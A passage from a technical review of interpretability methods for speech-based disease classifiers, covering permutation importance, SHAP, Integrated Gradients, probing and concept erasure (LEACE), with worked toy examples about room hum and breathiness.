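They also predicted house prices in Boston with a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs. An ordinary shuffle of one input, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. Guessing the average price for every house would have given an error of only about 84, so the model must have been predicting absurd prices for the shuffled cases. The restricted shuffle raised the error by only 0.72. Avoiding extrapolation does not explain all of this difference, because a restricted shuffle would give a correlated input a lower score even if the model extrapolated perfectly. The example also shows that Hooker and Mentch's formula offers limited reassurance, because it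 does not cover linear models with product terms. The random forest's scores differed much less between the two shuffles, as one might expect, because it averages prices in its training data and cannot predict one outside their range.

Zhu and Apley still try to answer the original question. Their method moves an input a small step from its observed value, records the change in output, and adds up these changes along paths that stay near the data. For the linear model, it gives β² at any correlation. The method requires that an input can change at least slightly while the others stay fixed. If two hum columns always agree, changing only one produces an impossible recording.

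*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) leaves the permutation score as it is and tests whether extrapolation has made it unreliable. A tree's prediction for a case comes from the training cases in the same leaf, so if shuffling an input sends cases to leaves whose training cases are far away, the forest is extrapolating. Even a harmless shuffle produces some distance, so *TRIP* adds a column of random numbers before training and compares each input with that column. In simulations with 500 cases, two inputs with a correlation of 0.75 gave p-values of about 0.0001, while the median p-value for independent inputs was well above 0.5.

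The test weakened as the number of inputs rose from 10 to 250 in samples of 50 to 150 cases, because distances become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. A study with 88 eGeMAPS features and 100 speakers falls within those ranges. A neural network has no leaves, so applying the test to one would require another measure of distance.

### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

Even without extrapolation, correlated inputs cause trouble for anyone who wants one ranking to hold for every network that training might produce. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such inputs can have all three of these properties:

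- Faithful: it places one input above another whenever the model's importance score for it is higher.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- Complete: it places one of any two inputs above the other, with no ties.

The proof needs two models that order a pair of inputs differently. Suppose one network relies on the hum column N₁ and another relies on N₂. A complete ranking must put one column above the other, say N₁ above N₂. Stability requires the same order for both networks. But N₂ has the higher score in the network that relies on it, so the ranking is not faithful to that network. Ranking N₂ above N₁ leads to the same contradiction for the other network. Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

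Such pairs of models are easy to construct when two inputs are interchangeable in the data. If a network gives the inputs unequal scores, swapping the weights applied to them produces a new network with the same expected error and the two scores swapped. If the training procedure favours neither input, each order is equally likely, and two training runs produce opposite rankings half the time.

The theorem applies when good models rank the same inputs in different orders. Correlation between inputs does not guarantee such a reversal, though the paper's broad wording suggests it does. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 and one has twice the effect of the other, every accurate model trained on enough data may rank them the same way.

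Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, averaging each input's importance over them, and accepting ties. Interchangeable inputs then have equal expected scores, and the variance of the averages is inversely proportional to the number of models. They recommend using at least 25 models. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue for averaging the models' predictions instead and measuring each input's importance to the combined model. This gave clearly better estimates for methods that retrain without an input, but their theory predicts little difference for permutation importance.

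Fisher and colleagues would report a range instead of an average. The range, which they call model class reliance, runs from the lowest to the highest reliance on an input among all models of a given kind that predict nearly as well as a reference model. Among networks that receive only the two hum columns and achieve 90% accuracy, reliance on N₁ ranges from 1 to 5. This shows that the data do not determine which column a network will use. Computing the range for real neural networks was an open problem when they wrote.

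Averages and ranges are useful to a researcher studying the disease or a training procedure. They are less useful to a hospital with one installed network, which needs to know what that network does. The hospital can give up stability and keep a ranking that is faithful and complete for its own network, as long as it repeats the analysis whenever the developer retrains the network.

### Inputs without a column

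Permutation importance can score a feature only if it corresponds to a column or set of columns in the input. A ten-second recording at 16,000 samples a second is a row of 160,000 numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Shuffling the 80,000th number across recordings would change one instant of sound and have almost no effect on any sensible classifier. Shuffling all 160,000 together would swap whole recordings, so voice, words and room would all change together. No smaller set of columns corresponds to hum. A researcher could measure the hum in each recording and put the results in a new column, but shuffling that column would not change the network's output because the network never receives it.

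The columns of an embedding can be permuted too, but information about hum may be spread over hundreds of them. Each column might then score close to zero, as the three microphones did, because the model can still get that information from the other columns when one is permuted.

Named acoustic measures are easier to interpret, but a single measure can reflect several signals. For example, breathiness and room noise both lower the harmonic-to-noise ratio. If shuffling the values of that ratio doubled a Parkinson's classifier's error, the classifier could be responding to either.

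## Can attribution scores explain a raw recording?

An attribution method divides a network's score for one recording into contributions from the parts of its input. These parts can be measures such as jitter, samples of the sound wave, or cells of a spectrogram, a grid that gives the sound's energy at each moment and frequency. Attribution therefore works on networks that receive raw audio, where permutation importance has no suitable column to shuffle. Clinical studies often use two attribution methods, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients.

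### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to predictions under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players and the score is the payoff. Starting from the model's average score, the method reveals the recording's inputs one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected score. The change can depend on the order, so the method averages over all orders. For input i in a set F of inputs, the Shapley value is

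φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is the set of inputs revealed before i, v(S) is the expected score when only those inputs are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly S comes before i.

Shapley values add up to the difference between the recording's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee prove that they are the only values that add up this way, give missing inputs no credit, and never lower an input's credit when the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof takes v, the expected score when some inputs are unknown, as given, so it doesn't show how to calculate it.

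Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v for every subset of the inputs. The 88 eGeMAPS features have about 3 × 10²⁶ subsets, so software approximates the values. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP evaluates v for a sample of the subsets and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values.

### Filling in the absent inputs

A network cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to supply the missing values. It can draw them from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values (independent filling), or only from recordings that match the known values (conditional filling). Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling but approximated it by assuming the inputs were independent.

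The choice matters even for the toy network. A recording with both hum and breathiness scores 2, and the average score over the 100 recordings is 0.

| What is known | Expected score, independent filling | Expected score, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Hum | 2 | 2 |
| Breathiness | 0 | 0.96 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Of the 50 breathy recordings, 37 have hum, so their average score is 0.74 × 2 − 0.26 × 2 = 0.96. With independent filling, hum adds 2 whether it comes first or second, so hum gets 2 and breathiness gets 0. With conditional filling, hum adds 2 if it comes first but only 1.04 if it comes second, which averages to 1.52. Breathiness adds 0.96 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.48. For a recording with hum and no breathiness, which also scores 2, conditional filling gives hum 2.48 and breathiness −0.48.

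Independent filling measures how much each input contributed to this network's output, while conditional filling measures how much learning each fact about the recording changes the expected score. For example, someone who learns that a speaker is breathy should expect a higher score, because breathy recordings in this dataset usually have hum.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that only independent filling is right for explaining a model. They distinguish a property of the person or object from the number the program receives. Breathiness and hum may be related in the world, but changing the number for one in the program's input does not change the number for the other.

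Chen and colleagues, who found that body mass index received credit in a mortality model only under conditional filling, also tested each kind of filling on a task that suits it. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked inputs with average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the inputs by independent filling than by conditional filling. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional filling identified more of the 40 because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. Independent filling suits an investigator who wants to know whether a network uses breathiness, because that question, like the loan applicant's, is about which inputs affect the model's output.

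Like an ordinary shuffle, independent filling creates combinations of inputs that never occur, so it can give different scores to networks whose outputs match on every real recording. In a recording with hum, for example, the hum column N₁ gets a score of 2 if the network computes 4N₁ − 2, but the two hum columns, N₁ and N₂, get 1 each if it computes 2N₁ + 2N₂ − 2. The theorem of Caraker and colleagues about correlated inputs also applies to SHAP rankings.

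### Integrated Gradients

The gradient of a network's score with respect to an input is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. It can be zero even when the input matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input caused the whole rise in the output.

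Their method, Integrated Gradients, chooses a baseline input x′ and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 steps along the line to approximate the integral, so the method is practical for inputs with thousands of parts.

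The contributions are relative to the baseline. Suppose hum and breathiness in the toy network can vary continuously between 0 and 1. With a baseline that has neither, a recording with both gets contributions of 4 for hum and 0 for breathiness, which add up to the difference between the recording's score of 2 and the baseline's score of −2. With a baseline that has hum but no breathiness, both contributions are zero, so an investigator who chose an empty recording of the patients' room as a "neutral" baseline would find that hum contributed nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for object recognition, but the toy network gives every recording in its dataset a score of 2 or −2.

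Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the actual inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. Shapley values give each input half because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer to the other somewhat subjective. Others have found counterexamples to their original argument that Integrated Gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note these counterexamples in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and prove uniqueness from different sets of properties.

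### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that we can't safely infer from a zero attribution that a model ignores an input, or from a positive one that raising the input would raise the score. People often make these inferences. The paper quotes a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

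The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, every input receives the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent filling have both properties, apart from some technical exceptions for Integrated Gradients.

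The problem arises in a network whose only input is the hum level, h. Suppose h is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the baseline data and is 0.5 in the recording being explained. With only one input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the network's score minus its average score on the baseline data. Suppose three such networks output h, 1 − h and a constant 0.5. All three score 0.5 both on this recording and on average, so the attribution for hum is zero in each. Yet more hum would raise the first score, lower the second and leave the third unchanged.

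This recording sits exactly at the average, but the proof shows that the same thing can happen with any recording and any attribution. Keep the network's behaviour near the recording fixed, and tilt its output for distant values until the average produces the desired attribution. Linearity extends the construction to networks with several inputs. Any test that tries to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour from the attribution alone then satisfies

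specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds of behaviour. Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 on both, and the theorem rules out doing better than such guessing.

The theorem has three conditions. The input must be continuous. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the investigator is asking about, because the proof depends on changing the slope of the network's output there. The investigator must also be unable to rule out networks that behave one way near the recording and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Ordinary networks built from ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative, can take this form. The theorem doesn't cover the toy network, whose inputs are yes/no, or SHAP with conditional filling, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result to hold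 for the latter.

Existing attribution methods satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from their results. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the theorem as proof of a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how well attributions work on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of which contained speech. They then used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was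 close to guessing.

### Direct queries and the case for attribution

Running the network on altered inputs escapes the theorem because the investigator observes the behaviour near the recording directly. An attribution mixes that behaviour with the network's behaviour far away. To find out whether a network is sensitive to an input, Bilodeau and colleagues propose sampling n values of the input near its actual value and checking whether the output moves. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and a sensitive network's output moves by at least ε somewhere within a distance δ, their formula for the test's sensitivity is

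1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

An insensitive network never fails the test, so specificity is perfect. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that must change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten inputs. Searching a recording's 160,000 samples without a hypothesis is therefore impractical. But an investigator who already suspects hum can add it at several levels and rerun the network a few times, as long as this changes little else in the recording.

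Attribution can be reliable when the model is known to be simple. For a linear model, SHAP with independent filling gives each input a score equal to its coefficient times its difference from the average, which describes the model's behaviour exactly. A clinic that applies logistic regression to named acoustic measures can therefore rely on SHAP values for the log-odds, though it could also read the coefficients directly.

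In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how simple a model of tabular data must be for explanations of it to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone does not. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees with any fixed limit. The second result is less reassuring than it sounds because, for trees of up to K levels, their proof relies on samples of about 2^K cases, which is more than a billion for 30 levels.

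A defender could also object that the standard is too strict, since evidence can be useful without excluding anything for certain. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the standard to future work, and they accept attributions as a heuristic for exploring data or debugging code. This seems the most defensible role for SHAP values in a study of a deep speech classifier. If they attribute a prediction to background noise, the investigator can test this by altering the noise, but a score of zero doesn't justify skipping the test.

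### From columns to sound

*Listening with Attention* (2026), a study of explanations for speech recognition, points out that hiding part of a recording breaks the continuity of the sound. Its review also describes gradient maps of spectrograms as often diffuse. An investigator has to decide whether to attribute the score to the waveform, a spectrogram or an early layer of the network, and how long a stretch of sound to treat as one part.

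Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, measured the effect of these choices. They trained wav2vec 2.0 classifiers to identify a speaker's gender, to tell 40 speakers apart, and to recognise the action, object and location in spoken commands. For each task they trained nine versions, differing only in random seed. Accuracy was about 99% or more on every task. If the versions use the same parts of a recording, a reliable method should highlight the same parts in each. Shen and colleagues therefore measured how much the 20% of parts with the highest attributions overlapped between pairs of versions. Random attributions would overlap by about 20%.

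They compared four methods:

- Saliency, which uses the plain gradient.
- Integrated Gradients, with silence as the baseline.
- Feature ablation, which replaces one part at a time with silence.
- LIME, which silences random combinations of parts and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

Without grouping the attributions, the overlap was mostly below 60%, and for LIME it was often barely above chance. Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent method, but its overlap was below 50% for most tasks. Its best result was a median of about 70% for gender, using attributions to the output of the network's first block of layers. That overlap varied widely between pairs. The choice of method generally affected the overlap more than the choice between waveform, spectrogram and early layer.

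Summing the attributions within 20-millisecond frames, or averaging them within words, did not help. For the spoken commands, the overlap never exceeded 60%, even at the word level. Silencing whole words from the start worked much better for these tasks, although results for location remained less consistent than those for action and object. Shen and colleagues suggest that a command's meaning depends on particular words, so removing one has a clear effect. Averaging many small, noisy attributions over the same word does not recover that effect.

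Silencing words did not give consistently reliable results for gender or speaker identity, where the evidence can run through the whole recording. Parkinson's detection is probably more like these tasks than like command recognition, because a breathy or unsteady voice affects many words. Some classifiers of cognitive impairment may be closer to command recognition, since they work on transcripts from which researchers can delete words.

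The overlap may be low because the methods are noisy or because the nine versions use different parts of the recording. Shen and colleagues assume that the versions use similar parts because they start from the same pretrained network and give nearly identical answers, but the two hum columns show that identical answers don't guarantee this. The study also measures only consistency, and a method could consistently highlight the wrong parts.

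### Maps of Parkinson's speech

Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech*, tested whether attributions highlight the right parts of a recording. Their classifier used HuBERT, a pretrained speech encoder similar to wav2vec 2.0, and distinguished 50 people with Parkinson's disease from 50 controls with 81% accuracy. HuBERT takes a waveform as input, so they added a step before it that converts a spectrogram back into sound. This let them calculate an attribution for each cell of the spectrogram. Each of the six methods they compared produces a saliency map, a picture of the spectrogram in which brighter cells have larger attributions.

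The maps were checked by keeping only the highlighted parts of the recording and measuring the classifier's confidence, and by removing those parts and measuring the drop in output. A second classifier was also trained to recognise Parkinson's disease from the maps.

| Method | Recordings where confidence rose on the highlighted part | Average loss of confidence on the highlighted part | Drop in output without the highlighted part | Accuracy of second classifier |
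|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 78.8% | 1.2% | 0.013 | 89% |
| Gradient SHAP | 76.6% | 2.3% | 0.004 | 84% |
| Guided Backprop | 75.2% | 1.6% | 0.005 | 87% |
| SmoothGrad | 75.1% | 1.9% | 0.004 | 86% |
| Saliency | 74.7% | 1.8% | 0.004 | 87% |
| Guided GradCAM | 65.0% | 5.2% | 0.001 | 78% |

Integrated Gradients scored best on each measure in the table, but most of the differences are smaller than the variation between the ten groups of speakers on which Mancini and colleagues tested the classifier. They conclude that the maps are faithful to the classifier. The first two columns support this, since the highlighted parts were usually enough to preserve the classifier's confidence. The third column supports it less well, because removing those parts hardly changed the output. Mancini and colleagues attribute the small drops to the classifier's generally uncertain outputs. The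 drops would also be small if signs of the disease ran through the whole recording, because the classifier could then rely on the parts that remained.

The paper gives no figures for random maps of the same size, so it is hard to say how good these results are. A classifier may also respond strangely to a recording with most of its sound removed. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to mathematical axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated such artefacts from faults in the model or the attribution method. *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds* (2026) does include a random control. Removing parts of a spectrogram in order of attribution reduced the model's output faster than removing them in random order, with a difference in the area under the curve of 0.11 for one task and 0.18 for another. This supports the maps for lung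 sounds but does not test Mancini and colleagues' maps of speech.

The second classifier's results also warrant caution. It reached 89% on the maps from Integrated Gradients and 82% on the original spectrograms, which Mancini and colleagues take as a sign that the maps isolate useful information. But they trained and tested it on different portions of the same small test groups. They describe balancing the diagnoses between the portions, but don't mention keeping each speaker's recordings in a single portion. If one person's recordings fell into both, the classifier could have learned to recognise individuals. The maps may also contain information about the first classifier's prediction, because Integrated Gradients calculates them from that classifier's output.

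Mancini and colleagues found that the maps, even if faithful, are hard for people to interpret. Different methods highlighted different regions of the same recording. The maps tended to favour high frequencies, which might reflect particular speech sounds, but breath and microphone hiss can also have energy there. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) also found disagreement among the four methods it compared on recordings of machines. All four emphasised low and middle frequencies, but some maps were finely detailed and others diffuse, and a map that looked plausible did not necessarily match what the model depended on.

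### Where a signal is and what it is

A saliency map assigns one number to each region of a recording, but a region can contain several signals. If a map highlights the gap between two words, the classifier may be responding to the length of the pause, the speaker's breath, or the room hum that becomes audible when the speaker stops.

Two small networks illustrate the difficulty. Their input is a recording divided into ten frames. Seven frames contain speech and have an energy of 10 each, and the other three are a pause and have an energy of 1 each, which comes from breath. The first network measures the length of the pause by counting the frames with an energy below 2. The second measures the amount of breath by adding up the energy in those frames. Both networks output 3 for this recording. The table gives their Shapley values for two baselines and the effect of a louder breath.

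| Network | Each pause frame, baseline of continuous speech | Each pause frame, baseline of silence | Score if the breath's energy rises to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the pause | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Measures the breath | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |

With continuous speech as the baseline, the networks produce identical maps, with three bright frames and seven blank ones. With silence as the baseline, the maps differ, but the one for the network that measures the pause is misleading. That network scores complete silence as a ten-frame pause, so the seven speech frames each get −1 and the pause frames get 0.

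Playing the highlighted sound to a clinician, as Mancini and colleagues suggest for future work, would not distinguish the two networks either, because the clinician would hear a pause containing a breath in both cases. Changing the loudness of the breath while keeping the pause the same length does distinguish them. So does replacing a speech frame with a silent frame, which raises only the score of the network that measures the pause. Replacing the speech frame with another breath frame does not, because it raises both scores to 4.

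## Does a readable signal in the activations count as a used one?

Saliency maps don't show which signal in a region matters. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's activations to detect a chosen signal, such as breathiness. Even if the probe succeeds, the network may not use that signal. Researchers developed erasure to test whether it does. They edit the activations until a linear probe can no longer detect the signal, then check whether the network's output changes.

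### Training a probe

The investigator runs labelled recordings through the network without changing its weights and stores the activations of one layer as a vector h for each recording. A linear probe for breathiness then computes

P(breathy) = g(w · h + b)

where w · h is a weighted sum of the activations and g converts the result to a probability. Training adjusts only w and b. In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, for example, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) trained linear probes to tell the sounds l and r apart from the activations of several wav2vec 2.0 networks. They used 4,000 spoken words for training and 2,000 for testing, and the probes were right 90% to 99% of the time.

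High accuracy from a linear probe shows that some weighted sum of the activations separates the classes. A network may store a property in a form that no weighted sum can recover, so some researchers prefer probes with hidden layers. Davies and Khakzar (2024) review the dispute over these probes in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. A more flexible probe can find more, but it can also learn the task on its own. In their extreme example, engineers attach a language model to a fixed image encoder and train the language model to write captions. The language model fits the definition of a probe, but much of its success comes from its own abilities.

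In the toy network, a probe that receives both hidden units puts all its weight on v and predicts breathiness perfectly. A probe that receives only u does best by predicting "breathy" whenever there is hum, which is right for 74 of the 100 recordings. Unit u encodes only hum, so the 74% accuracy comes entirely from the correlation between hum and breathiness.

### Random labels and untrained networks

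In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and trained new probes to predict these tags. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising each word's tag.

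A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores selectivity. Measuring selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

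A clinical version of this control would give each speaker a random label. If the same speakers appear in the training and test recordings, a probe could predict these labels by recognising voices, and its accuracy on the real property would be suspect too. When there is nothing to memorise, control probes should do no better than guessing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this pattern for small networks trained on symbol sequences. Probes for a yes/no property scored nearly 100% with the real labels and about 50% when the labels were shuffled across sequences.

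To test whether a network learned the property or merely passed it on from the input, investigators probe a network with random weights. Probing with random labels can't test this. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema's probes distinguished l from r with 62% to 71% accuracy on untrained networks. Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, also found better-than-chance results on an untrained HuBERT. They attribute part of probing success to the random mixing of the input into many activations, which gives a linear probe more features to use.

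The size of this effect depends on the property. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and probed them during training. After only 100 training steps, probes could already classify pitch as high or low for a given speaker with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances misses and false alarms) of about 0.74. Full training raised it to about 0.85. The score for identifying phonemes, the individual speech sounds, rose from 0.18 to between 0.76 and 0.83. A probe that reads pitch from a depression classifier's embedding may therefore show little more than that the recordings contained pitch.

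### Readable but unused

Networks can retain information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still read tense from the simplest of these networks with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

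Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probing accuracy for tense fell from 84% to 60% in the simplest network. Clinical classifiers built on pretrained speech encoders inherit information in the same way. But pretraining does not explain all of it. In an artificial task that depended only on the first letters of two strings, the researchers inserted the letter c at random into half the strings, and probes could still detect it well above chance.

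A probe's weights can also be a weak guide to what a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few entries from a learned dictionary. Of the 100 entries most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 entries important to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% of the model's true/false answers, compared with 6% for entries important only to the probe and 1% for random entries. On held-out statements, with larger sets of entries, the first two figures were closer, at 12% and 9%.

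### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to test use by making a network "forget" a property. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and erased properties by iterative null-space projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove from the activations the directions that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until the probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

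For a probe with a single weight vector w, the second step replaces the activations h with h − w(w · h) / (w · w), so the probe's weighted sum is zero for every input.

Any edit might harm the network, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage as erasing the property, the test gives no evidence that the network uses the property. The second control gives the property's true value back to the later layers and retrains them. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the loss.

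BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly when they were visible in the input. Erasing information about coarse parts of speech from its activations lowered this to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to only 89.7%. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for guessing, but erasing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase beginnings alone shows that a property can be readable from a layer without affecting what follows.

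The weakness of null-space projection is how much it removes. To erase grammatical roles, such as subject and object, it removed 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions. BERT's accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also lowered it to 12.3%.

### Mean projection and LEACE

Newer methods rely on the average activations of each class. Mean projection removes the directions that separate these averages, without training a probe. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that equal class averages are exactly what linear erasure requires: when the averages are equal, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any of the usual (convex) losses. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the mean squared change. For a single yes/no property, its formula reduces to

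x′ = x − c × [a · (x − μ)] / (a · c)

Here x is the vector of activations, μ is its average, and c lists the covariance of each activation with the property. The vector a equals Σ⁺c, where Σ⁺ is the inverse (or pseudoinverse) of the activations' covariance matrix. Up to scale, a contains the weights of the least-squares probe for the property. The formula computes this probe's output, then subtracts from every activation the part that varies with that output. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction.

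Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiments with all three methods. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words, which is 57.0% without any edit. Each cell shows the accuracy after erasing the property, followed by the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

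| Property | Null-space projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 17.0% / 9.2% | 44.6% / 56.7% | 48.2% / 56.5% |
| Fine part of speech | 13.9% / 4.7% | 34.2% / 56.7% | 37.6% / 56.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | 33.3% / 54.3% | 48.6% / 56.9% | 50.4% / 56.7% |

For grammatical roles and fine-grained parts of speech, null-space projection reduced accuracy more when it removed random directions than when it removed the directions encoding the property. A drop in accuracy after such an edit is therefore no evidence that the model uses the property.

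This weakens some of the original claims. With visible words, Elazar and colleagues had found that erasing fine parts of speech lowered accuracy to 12.3%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 56.5%. In the repetition, null-space projection needed more steps, and accuracy was higher after erasing fine parts of speech (14.6%) than after erasing random directions (4.9%). The claim about grammatical roles also failed the random control, and only the claim about coarse parts of speech passed. Mean projection and LEACE support all three claims, but with much smaller effects. Erasing grammatical roles with LEACE lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 86.8%, not to 7.1%.

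The erasure method also affects where a property appears to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, null-space projection had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to calculate the edit. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) calculated edits on one part of their data and tested them on another, where some of the information the edits were meant to erase was still readable. Speaker identity in HuBERT was especially hard to confine to a few directions that also worked for new speakers. The same problem would probably arise in a clinical dataset with 100 speakers, for any property that varies mainly between people.

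### Erasing breathiness from the toy network

The toy network shows a problem that better erasure does not solve. Breathiness has a covariance of 0.12 with u and 0.25 with v, and the best probe reads v alone, so a · (x − μ) / (a · c) equals (v − 0.5) / 0.25. LEACE therefore makes two replacements:

- u becomes u − 0.48(v − 0.5)
- v becomes 0.5

The first moves every score by 4 × 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.96, while the second has no effect on the score. LEACE has to edit u because hum and breathiness are correlated, so a probe could otherwise get some information about breathiness from u.

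The table compares the scores after each kind of erasure. Mean projection here is the plain version, which does not restore the original average activations.

| Edit | Hum and breathiness | Hum only | Breathiness only | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 90% |
| Breathiness, LEACE | 1.04 | 2.96 | −2.96 | −1.04 | 90% |
| Breathiness, mean projection | −0.31 | 1.25 | −3.56 | −2 | 55% |
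| Breathiness, null-space projection | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Hum, LEACE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Null-space projection removes v, but a probe can still get 74% from u, so the method removes u as well, which makes breathiness look as important as hum. LEACE leaves the accuracy at 90%, but an investigator who measured the change in score would conclude that the network uses breathiness about half as much as hum.

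The edited network computes 4u − 1.92v − 1.04 from the original activations, so erasing breathiness made the output depend on breathiness. Conversely, suppose training had produced a network with this formula. Its average score would be the same for breathy and non-breathy recordings, because the direct effect of breathiness cancels the effect of its correlation with hum. Erasing breathiness with LEACE would change none of its scores, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the network does not use breathiness.

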